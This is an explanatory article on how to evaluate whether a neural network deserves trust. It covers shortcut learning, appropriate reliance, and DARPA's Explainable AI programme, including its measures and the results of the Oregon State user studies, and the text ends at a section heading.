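# Evaluating when a neural network can be trusted, why it fails and how to correct it, with DARPA's Explainable AI programme

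## What would justify trusting a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages, guide robots and generate chatbots' replies. Their users usually cannot tell why a network gave a particular answer, and a network that did well in its developers' tests can still fail in a hospital or on a road. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. The programme framed this problem as a list of questions an end user would want answered. An end user is someone who depends on a system's output and knows the task, but need not know machine learning. According to *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis,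 Glenski and colleagues, 2020), the announcement also brought the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among researchers.

A radiologist is a good example of an end user. Suppose a network processes every chest X-ray taken in her hospital and flags those it classifies as pneumonia. She sees the X-ray and the flag, and has to decide whether to accept the network's classification.

### How the network learns

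The X-ray enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Layers of simple units, often called neurons, transform these numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed operation such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on the result. The last layer outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the X-ray if that number exceeds a threshold. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, defines a neural network as a function built by composing simple layers, with many adjustable parameters, up to trillions. The values the units produce for a particular X-ray are called its activations. They differ from one X-ray to another, while the weights stay fixed once the network is in use.

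The weights typically start out as random numbers, so the first outputs are worthless. To improve them, developers assemble training data: in this case thousands of films, each with a clinician's label of "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The training procedure runs films through the network, computes a "loss" that measures how far the outputs lie from the labels, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

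w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η a small step size. This is gradient descent, and it is nearly all there is to the learning. Nobody tells the network what pneumonia looks like. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, the first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into more complex patterns such as objects.

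Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of labels. The system acts, receives a reward for the action, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to increase future reward. Developers could train a network this way to order the radiologist's worklist, with a higher reward the sooner she reaches the urgent films. Training optimizes the reward exactly as the developers wrote it, which may not be what the patients need.

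Every weight in a trained network is a number that can be read from a file, but a radiologist who opened the file would find no entry stating that a cloudy patch in the lower left lung suggests pneumonia. Most weights act on the outputs of other units, which depend on others again, so the effect of a single weight on the answer varies with the X-ray. The number of weights is also an obstacle. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this point even about simple models that only add up weighted features. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, they argued, no one can reasonably expect a user to understand it, even if she can inspect each weight.

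*AI and World Models* (2026) goes much further, arguing that any theory of a large network would be a vast, unstructured catalogue of facts that depend on billions of weights, and that neither future engineers nor a superintelligence could simplify it. This has not been established, and researchers in the field of interpretability are betting that it is wrong. They try to reverse-engineer a trained network into structure that people can understand. *Math for AI safety* adds that they must validate the proposed structure by intervening on the network, because a readable description alone proves little. The radiologist need not wait for the outcome, but if the network's reasons can be recovered at all, someone has to extract them from the weights and then check the extraction.

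She is more likely to get a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision without changing the model. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, greys out patches of an image in many combinations, records how the model's output changes, and fits a short list of weighted patches to the results. A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation that highlights the regions of the film that contributed most to the output. A post-hoc explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computed. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local faithfulness, meaning accuracy for inputs close to the one in question, since a completely faithful explanation would often have to be the full description of the model. Even a faithful saliency map shows only where the influential pixels are, not why they mattered, and a radiologist who sees the right lung highlighted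 may well supply the missing reason herself.

### What a test score covers

Developers hold back some of the labelled films from training as test data, then report the network's accuracy, which is the share of test films it classifies correctly. This figure can mislead. If 5 films in 100 show pneumonia, a program that never reports pneumonia is 95% accurate even though it misses every case.

The larger problem is where the test films come from. Developers commonly split one collection at random, so the training and test films come from the same hospitals, scanners and kinds of patient. Statisticians call such a test set "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. The score then estimates how well the network will do on more films of the same sort. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. A shift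 can occur when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to admit more children, or when a second hospital installs the software.

Some networks fail when the data shifts, often because they rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions of use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the film. Because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, the classifier could make decent predictions from the token without learning much about the disease.

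Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn by the tests those rules would pass, and the same sorting works for X-rays. A rule that flags any film containing a white pixel fails on the training data. Memorising the training films works on those films but fails on the test films. The token rule passes on both and fails only on films from elsewhere. A rule based on the state of the lungs passes all three tests. A random split therefore cannot distinguish the token rule from the lung rule, and adding more films of the same kind only makes the score more precise.

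### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, while trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for a stated use under stated conditions. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call the two "entirely disentangled", because people can trust a system that does not deserve it and distrust one that does. They also say that trust always concerns a "contract", a particular behaviour that the system must be able to maintain in a particular context. For example, a contract could require a network to miss at most one pneumonia in twenty on adult films from a particular scanner, whereas "is good at X-rays" is too vague to be a contract. A network that can be trusted to meet the pneumonia contract can still be unfit for children's films.

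Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. The radiologist must decide whether to trust the prediction with each film, while the hospital must decide whether to trust the model when it considers buying the software.

Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A radiologist who trusts a network because its interface looks polished has unwarranted trust, even if the network is excellent. Their test is a thought experiment that could also be run in practice, which is to make the network worse and see whether her trust falls.

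Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on the flag. It often accompanies trust but does not require it. A radiologist with forty films left and half an hour to go may follow a flag that she doubts. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats "reliance without trust" as a separate possibility. Philosophers still disagree on whether trust is anything more than reliance, as *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) notes, but evaluators can leave that debate alone as long as they do not measure one and report it as the other. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against this because a user's trust rating does not show whether she relies on the system in the right cases. Her agreement with the flag does not show this either, since she might have reached the same diagnosis without it. Most of the experiments they review therefore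 record the user's decision before and after she sees the advice.

The right cases are easy to state. The network is right or wrong about a film, and the radiologist accepts or rejects its output. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use these names for the four combinations:

| | Radiologist accepts | Radiologist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
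| **Network wrong** | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

Appropriate reliance means correct adherence and corrective overriding. Detrimental adherence is also known as overreliance, and detrimental overriding as under-reliance or disuse.

More trust, by itself, moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, which reduces disuse but increases overreliance. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that the remedy for overreliance is the ability to identify reasons not to rely, which a general willingness to rely does not include.

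A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Let p be the network's accuracy, a the share of its right outputs that the radiologist accepts, and b the share of its wrong outputs that she accepts. Pneumonia is a yes-or-no question, so to reject an output is to give the opposite answer, and the share of final decisions that are right is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

If a network reads 100 films and gets 80 right, a radiologist who accepts 80% of its outputs indiscriminately makes 68 right decisions, 64 by accepting right outputs and 4 by rejecting wrong ones. A colleague who also accepts 80 outputs, but 72 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, makes 72 + 12 = 84 right decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that when a network is right two times in three and a user follows it two times in three, the user may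 be right anywhere from one time in three to every time.

Suppose a better interface leads the first radiologist to accept every output. Her right decisions rise from 68 to 80, but she now accepts all the network's errors, and the hospital would get the same result without her. To do better than the network alone, she has to reject more wrong outputs than right ones, so (1 − p)(1 − b) must exceed p(1 − a). As Mishra and colleagues point out, the accuracy of the pair cannot show whether an improvement came from accepting outputs more readily or from getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. It also gives all errors equal weight, though a missed pneumonia may be far worse than a needless second look.

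People do not use tools they distrust, and an accurate network helps nobody if everyone ignores it. That is a reason to want people to trust a network that has earned it, but not a reason to maximise trust, which Davis and colleagues liken to "metric hacking". They recommend that researchers measure whether an explanation helps people perform a task, and let trust grow from experience with a system that works.

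### What an evaluation has to establish

Evaluators therefore need to know under what conditions the network succeeds and fails, what causes a given failure, and whether an attempted correction has removed it. These questions call for different kinds of evidence, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Evaluators learn when a network succeeds or fails by observing its behaviour over many cases. They need labelled films from the intended use, and they need to measure performance separately on slices, which are subsets that share some property, such as films from portable scanners or films of patients over eighty. They can do this without looking inside the network, but they have to defend the test. According to Jacovi and colleagues, its validity rests on the assumptions that the data are correctly labelled and representative, that their source hardly changes over time,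 and that the metric expresses the contract. They also imagine a model that is right only half the time but reliably better on some types of case than on others. A user who knew which types could still use it. An average score would not identify those types, and neither would a saliency map for one film, which does not show how often the network errs.

Observing where a network's errors occur is not enough to find their cause. Suppose the network does badly on films from a second hospital, which has a different scanner, older patients, no metal token on its films, and another clinician who writes the labels. Any of these differences could be responsible, and because they occur together, a thousand more films from that hospital would not separate them. An intervention can. The evaluator erases the token from a film, leaves everything else unchanged, and compares the two outputs, then adds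 the token to a film that never had it. Explanations can help by suggesting which causes to test. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. This is data leakage, information in the training data that will be absent in use. Someone who studied only the raw data and predictions would be unlikely to notice it, whereas an explanation would list the number among the reasons for a prediction. A suspected cause still has to be tested, and a test on a handful of films shows only that the token can change the output, not how many of the network's errors it accounts for.

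A correction is a change to the model, its data or the system around it, meant to remove an identified failure. Developers might blank out the corner of every film where the token appears and retrain the network. Even if they identified the cause correctly, the new network may recognise the hospital from some other trace, such as its scanner's contrast setting. Evaluators therefore have to compare the old and new versions on films that the developers used for neither training nor repair. These should include the kinds of film the old network misread and the kinds it read correctly, in case the repair has introduced new errors. The original test set is a poor measure of the repair because the token helped the old network on those films, so a successful repair may well lower the score.

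It is also possible to correct a failure without knowing its cause. The hospital could send all films from the troublesome scanner to the radiologist with no flag attached. The network would be as faulty as before, and the hospital would need evidence that the routing catches every such film and that she has time to read them.

Either sort of correction changes what the radiologist relies on. Her mental model, her picture of how the network works and where it goes wrong, comes from experience with the old version. After retraining, she may keep rejecting flags that are now correct, or accept new errors where the old network was reliable. Testing the network alone therefore cannot show whether she and the network together make fewer mistakes than before.

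## What did DARPA ask for in 2016?

DARPA's plan for its Explainable AI programme included testing the person and the system together. DARPA posted the call for research proposals, DARPA-BAA-16-53, on 10 August 2016. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016) describes the aim as a suite of machine-learning techniques that would enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

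DARPA saw the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI programs drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print the steps that led to a conclusion. But they were expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world. Models that learned from data worked better but produced no readable steps. The printed steps had not been a full answer either. David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha, who led its evaluation team, point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

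### The analyst and the operator

DARPA answered bidders' questions in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), dated 26 August. The intended user was an expert in the task but not in machine learning. DARPA would choose people of average expertise for the later tests, and developers did not have to tailor explanations to what each person knew. Explanations had to give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision, but they did not have to persuade anyone that they were correct. DARPA welcomed research on how explanations create trust, but trust between people and machines in general was out of scope.

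DARPA chose two jobs for these users. In the first, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large collections of video, images and text. The algorithm might flag a clip as showing two trucks being loaded, and she has to decide whether to pursue the lead, report it or drop it. Such algorithms produce many false alarms, and the analyst also has to notice if their performance drifts as the data change.

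In the second job, an operator tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone that learned to fly missions by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The operator reviews what the drone did and why, then decides which future missions to give it. DARPA wanted explanations of the drone's higher-level decisions, not its motor control. It also warned that operating conditions often differ from the design specifications and that people would use the system in ways its designers had not anticipated.

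The operator's job is harder to support because he commits to flights before they happen, whereas the analyst can check a recommendation against the clip before she acts on it. An explanation of why the drone turned left on one flight helps the operator only if the same reasons will determine what it does in different weather and over different ground.

### Six questions and what would answer them

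*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for a meeting with bidders on 11 August, lists six questions from a user of existing systems and six statements the same user could make in reply with an explainable system. Gunning did not specify what evidence would entitle a user to make each statement; the third column gives a reasonable standard.

| User's question | Intended result | Evidence that would support it |
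|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why | The output changes when an evaluator alters the features that the explanation cites |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not | A specific change to the input produces the alternative output |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed | Accuracy on each slice of cases from the intended use |
| When do you fail? | I know when you fail | Error rates on each slice, including conditions absent from training |
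| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you | Users accept right outputs and reject wrong ones |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred | After a change, the error becomes rarer on fresh cases and others do not become more common |

Answering the first question requires the same kind of intervention as erasing the metal token from an X-ray. Answering "Why not something else?" also requires a comparison, for instance between the clip of two trucks being loaded and one of two trucks parked. Many explanations do not provide one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A user who saw only the first map might think she had learned why the network chose "husky", although the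 second would justify "flute" equally well.

Answering the questions about success and failure requires tests, because explanations of flights in clear weather would not show how the drone handles fog. To help users decide when to trust a system, DARPA expected systems to convey how confident they were. This helps only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and if the user then relies on it less.

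In the last row, the user asks how to correct an error, but with the explainable system she learns only why it occurred. The operator may learn that the drone mistook a river for a road and still have no way to change this.

### Three ways to produce an explanation

DARPA outlined three technical strategies and invited others. One of these, deep explanation, means modifying a deep network (one with many layers) or adding to it so that it learns more explainable features or generates explanations itself. One option was to train a second network to write the explanations. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update on the programme, illustrated the idea with a photograph of a bird that the system labels a downy woodpecker, giving as reasons its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. These reasons describe the species fairly, but the classifier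 may not have used the red spot, because DARPA's description of the technique allowed the second network to generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features in the first. An evaluator could test whether the classifier relies on the spot by recolouring the crown and checking whether the label changes.

Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow from the start. DARPA's examples included Bayesian Rule Lists, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues had used to predict strokes. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. Rudin describes a list of three rules, produced by a related method, that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes to predict whether they will be arrested again. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 factors.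 Users can read the rule list itself, so they don't need a separate explanation, which might misrepresent how the model works.

Model induction treats a trained model as a black box. It feeds in many inputs, records the outputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. DARPA's example was LIME. The strategy is attractive because it works with almost any model. DARPA also suggested that later techniques might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This suggestion was risky because a plausible story can be false, and its plausibility makes the error harder for a user to spot.

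Developers also had to design an interface for their method's output. DARPA weighted the interface and the model equally when it judged proposals. It preferred interfaces that let the user ask follow-up questions, but would accept a single explanation if that was good enough.

### The assumed price of explainability

DARPA said there was an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It wrote that often the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. Gunning's slides plotted about a dozen techniques on a graph of accuracy against explainability, with the explainability axis marked "notional". The graph showed what researchers believed and was not based on an experiment.

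Rudin objected that no data generated the figure and that neither axis was quantified. She doubted that anyone could draw it fairly, since it would mean comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also rejected the premise that accuracy is a matter of comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Accuracy improved more when her team could interpret the results, find problems in the data, fix them and train again.

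Rudin's argument is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity (using few features or rules), particularly in extremely small models.

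DARPA's test problems centred on video, images and simulated vehicles, where Rudin's evidence is weakest. Neither her grid project nor a notional graph shows whether DARPA was right about them. The assumption still shaped the programme, because DARPA set out to fund a range of techniques so that future developers could choose how much accuracy to trade for explainability, or the reverse.

### The planned experiments

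For the main tests DARPA laid down a sequence of seven steps:

1. The evaluator gives developers a problem, with training data or a simulator, and describes the tasks that users might face.
2. The developers train an explainable model for those tasks.
3. They combine it with their explanation interface.
4. Users work on the tasks while the system delivers its decisions and explains them.
5. The decisions and explanations affect the users' performance, for better or worse.
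6. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy and how well the explanations help users understand and manage the system.
7. The evaluator tests existing machine-learning techniques, with a basic interface, on the same problem.

The seventh step supplies a baseline, and it would also have tested the supposed trade-off between explainability and performance. If the explainable model performed as well as the best existing technique on the same problem, there was no trade-off on that problem.

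Gunning and Aha later set out four experimental conditions. In three of them, users would work with the explainable system and receive full explanations, partial explanations with some component removed, or no explanations. In the fourth, a control group would use a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

Interpreting a result requires all of these conditions. For example, analysts might make the right decision on 80% of clips with the control system, 76% with the explainable system when its explanations are off, and 82% when they are on. The explanations would improve accuracy with the explainable system by six percentage points, but a unit that replaced its existing software would gain only two, because the explainable model gives worse advice without them. A study without the control group would show only the six-point gain. The partial condition helps to identify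 what produced that gain. If users did just as well with only a confidence score and no reasons, the reasons contributed little.

DARPA envisaged three levels of testing at different costs. Developers could run fully automated checks as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month, they could recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. More intensive studies, in which people performed complex tasks, would take place once a year. The Mechanical Turk studies had an obvious weakness, because the programme was about expert users such as intelligence analysts, and few of the website's workers do that job.

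### Five measures of an explanation

Gunning's slides listed five measures of an explanation's effectiveness: user satisfaction, mental model, task performance, trust and correctability. Satisfaction meant users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation was. A high rating does not show that the explanation answered any of the six questions, because users can be satisfied with an explanation that taught them nothing.

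In the mental-model tests, the user would have to predict what the system would do next and how it would respond if she intervened, and assess its strengths and weaknesses. Task performance meant whether the explanation improved her decisions, and experimenters could add artificial tasks to diagnose what she had understood. For trust, the slides specified "appropriate future use and trust", which Gunning and Aha define as the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to.

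The programme's psychologists linked these measures in a causal chain, in which explanations should improve mental models and performance, and these should produce appropriate trust (*Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, 2019). The same review warns that performance can have several dimensions. For example, a drone that stops to consult its operator may be slower than one that does not, but more likely to succeed. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) added measures of the explanation's quality and of the curiosity that leads users to seek explanations.

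Whether the chain holds is an empirical question. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites researchers who argue that neither subjective ratings nor mental-model scores are good predictors of how well an explanation works for a human-AI team, and who recommend measuring the team's performance directly. If they are right, a developer cannot replace the harder measures at the end of the chain with the easier ones early in it. DARPA's plan called for both, so its experiments could in principle have shown whether one step failed to lead to the next.

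More seriously, none of the five measures directly checks whether an explanation is faithful. Rudin gives the example of rearrest prediction, where most models use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a separate explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A user who learned that rule might do well when asked to predict the system's outputs but still be wrong about how it reached them. The user could not correct the system by deleting race from its inputs, because race was never one of them. Developers can test faithfulness without recruiting users, so DARPA could have included this test in its automated checks.

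Correctability covered identifying errors, correcting them and continuing to train the system. Gunning marked it "Extra Credit". In its call, DARPA had already promised only that users would understand the system's strengths, its weaknesses and "perhaps" how to correct its mistakes. It described correction as the most sophisticated capability on its list and beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time. In 2019 Gunning and Aha still showed correctability as extra credit in their diagram of the framework, but they left it out of their table of measurement categories. A team could therefore do well on every required measure without enabling users to fix anything, even though how to correct errors was one of the six questions that motivated the programme.

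### Who did the work

DARPA planned a four-year programme in two phases, starting in May 2017. During the first 18 months, developers would demonstrate their systems on problems they chose themselves. During the remaining 30 months, they would compete on common problems set by a government evaluator. Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA selected 11, so development alone would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years if every team's funding fell within that range.

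Gunning and Aha list three teams that worked on both problem areas, three on autonomy only and five on data analysis only:

| Team | Area | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Additional networks that explain a first one |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained network to build a causal model of it |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Graphs that break a scene or task into parts, causes and goals |
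| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Programs in which networks make the choices at marked points |
| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Autonomy | A cognitive model that translates between a drone's network and its user |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Reinforcement learning that traces behaviour to influential training data |
| SRI International | Analysis | Answers about images, with the visual evidence for them |
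| Raytheon BBN | Analysis | Neurons labelled with concepts such as "wheel" |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Analysis | Probabilistic logic models that users can inspect and debug |
| Texas A&M University | Analysis | Simple models that mimic deep ones |
| Rutgers University | Analysis | Training examples chosen to teach users how the model infers |

Some of these teams tried for the extra credit. The Dallas interface let users debug a model and suggest alternative explanations, and PARC planned a module to let test pilots refine and train the system. Charles River Analytics came closest to testing causes. Its method systematically included or removed concepts that a user would recognise and recorded the effect on the network. Pedestrian detection was one of its first test problems.

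A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation with researchers from MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University. DARPA wanted the team to summarise existing theories within a year and deliver a computational model within two. The model was meant to predict how effective an explanation would be, and the team would check the predictions against the developers' results.

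DARPA had not chosen an evaluator when it issued the call. By November 2017 it had appointed the Naval Research Laboratory, which prepared an evaluation framework with the psychologists' help. In the first phase, the developers ran their own evaluations on test problems they had proposed. Independent testing was to begin only in the second phase, with the government evaluator in charge and the developers assisting. This makes the common problems the most important part of the design, because without them nobody could compare one team's explanations with another's. The programme later dropped both the common problems and the computational model.

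The final product was to be a library of software modules. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the library as a toolkit that could be used to build future explainable systems and refined further for defence or commercial use. Its immediate users would be developers. An analyst or operator would benefit only after someone had used it to build a system and tested that system on her task.

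## What did the programme's experiments find?

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies between 2017 and 2021. *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *Applied AI Letters*, reports that researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or over Zoom. The other 10,800 worked alone, on websites such as Mechanical Turk.

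Turek, who succeeded Gunning as programme manager in 2019, gives DARPA's main conclusions in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable for edge cases, the unusual inputs at the limits of what a system can handle. Interpreting an explanation also took mental effort, which could make users perform worse.

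These conclusions are plausible. An analyst who already judges 95 clips in 100 correctly can improve on only five, and when the algorithm is right she loses nothing by accepting its output without reading the explanation. But the slides give no effect sizes, and for most of these conclusions they cite only a May 2019 report on the first phase, when each team tested its own system on its own problem. The individual experiments are better evidence, and Oregon State University's team published a series of related ones.

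### Saliency maps and reward bars

The Oregon State team wanted users to be able to say when they would let an agent act for them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues began with a simple strategy game they had built. An agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point, it had to attack an object in one quadrant, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

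For each possible attack, the agent estimated the total reward it would collect from then on, and it chose the attack with the highest estimate. The researchers had split the reward into six types, such as "enemy fort destroyed", and trained a separate network to estimate each:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

where s is the state of the game and a is the attack. One kind of explanation, the reward bars, displayed these separate estimates for every attack. Since the agent added up the same numbers to make its choice, the bars were faithful to that last step, though they did not explain how the networks had arrived at the numbers. The other kind was a set of saliency maps. To make them, the researchers altered one property of an object at a time, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and coloured the object more brightly the more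 the estimates changed.

The 124 participants had never taken an AI course, and 97 of them had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. They were split into four groups, which saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

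Only the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005; a difference this large would arise about once in 200 such experiments if the explanations had no effect). The bars seem to have helped more than the maps. Everyone who saw bars, taken together, gave significantly better descriptions than everyone who did not (p = 0.012), but the difference for maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

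The bars also exposed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's play. During training the agent had sometimes attacked at random, as reinforcement learning often requires. Its estimates still included penalties for hitting friends this way, even though it no longer attacked at random. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars. The maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction. Of the 15 who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

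The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved with practice. At some points the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere when it could have saved a friend, and every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three other points, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. Some participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

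A participant could therefore describe the agent fairly well and still not know what it would do next. The predictions matter more to the operator DARPA had in mind, who has to decide which missions to give a drone.

### An agent that looks ahead

The agent in the tank game was model-free, meaning it estimated the value of each action directly without predicting what the game would look like afterwards. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* recounts the whole Oregon State series. In it, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues say they began to suspect that people struggled to form a coherent mental model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model itself.

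Researchers in the programme built a model-based agent for a game made with the editor of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Two players buy troops, which march along two lanes and attack the enemy's bases. Before each purchase, one network ranks the possible actions, another predicts the state that would follow each promising pair of moves by the two players, and a third estimates who would win from there. The agent arranges the results in a search tree and picks the action that does best against the opponent's strongest replies. Users could look through part of this tree to see what the agent had predicted.

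Twenty-two students then tried to assess an agent, 11 with model-based explanations and 11 with model-free ones. The model-based group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on an explanation, and the model-free group made 20. Ten of the 11 people in the model-based group made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 in the model-free group.

This is weak evidence of better understanding. The model-free interface showed a tree only one level deep, so its users had less to talk about, and the count did not measure whether their statements were true. Even the nine "bug reports" in the model-based group could include remarks that an explanation was confusing. Still, a user who sees that an agent predicts three enemy marines can check that prediction against the next round of the game, but she cannot check a bare estimate of future reward this way.

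### After-Action Review for AI

While they watched people use the explanations, Dodge and colleagues noticed another difficulty. Participants had to work out how the agent reasoned, and they also had to invent a method for finding out. The team adapted one from the US Army, which in the 1970s had developed the After-Action Review, a structured discussion of what happened in an exercise and why. In After-Action Review for AI, a facilitator guides one or more assessors through seven steps:

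1. The facilitator defines the domain, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor states what they learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor states what they learned from all of them together.

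Dodge, Khanna and colleagues report that participants in early trials said the review process helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled experiment to test whether the process also helped people perform better. The 65 participants knew strategy games but had never studied AI, and a coin flip decided which of them used the review process. They all saw the same game and search-tree explanations, and all had to find errors in the agent's reasoning.

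The explanations contained ten known errors, which the researchers called bugs. All were based on errors the agent made naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot tests had rarely spotted them. In one, the agent predicted that its enemy would have two troops of one type in the next round, although the enemy had only one building that could produce them and could make only one per round. In another, the agent estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% if it bought one marine and 0.1% if it bought two.

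All participants predicted the agent's next action and said what it had done. Those using the review process also explained why they thought it had done this and what they would change. They answered similar questions about each problem they found, could label it in their own words, and had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another.

| Average per participant | With the review process | Without it |
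|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision: bugs found per report | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, although the one for precision only just was (p = 0.046). People who report more problems usually find more real ones but also raise more false alarms, so an increase in both recall and precision is a good result. The recall figures in the table imply that people using the process were about three times as likely to find any particular bug. Khanna and colleagues say almost six times, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 40% of one group and 10% of another find a bug, the first group is four times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is six.

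The cause of the gain is less certain. The process combined extra questions, labels and a fixed order of work, and its users spent significantly longer on the task, so any of these could explain some of the gain. People who labelled problems with concepts from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to score higher, but those who understood the agent better may have thought of better labels.

Even with help, the average participant missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. Participants had about two hours, including a tutorial, and knew beforehand that the agent would lose. An operator might have more time, but would not have a researcher to point out two decisions that each contained five known errors. The experiment shows that a method of inspection can make the same explanation much more useful. It did not test whether finding the bugs helped people decide when to let the agent play.

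### Agents that could not be explained

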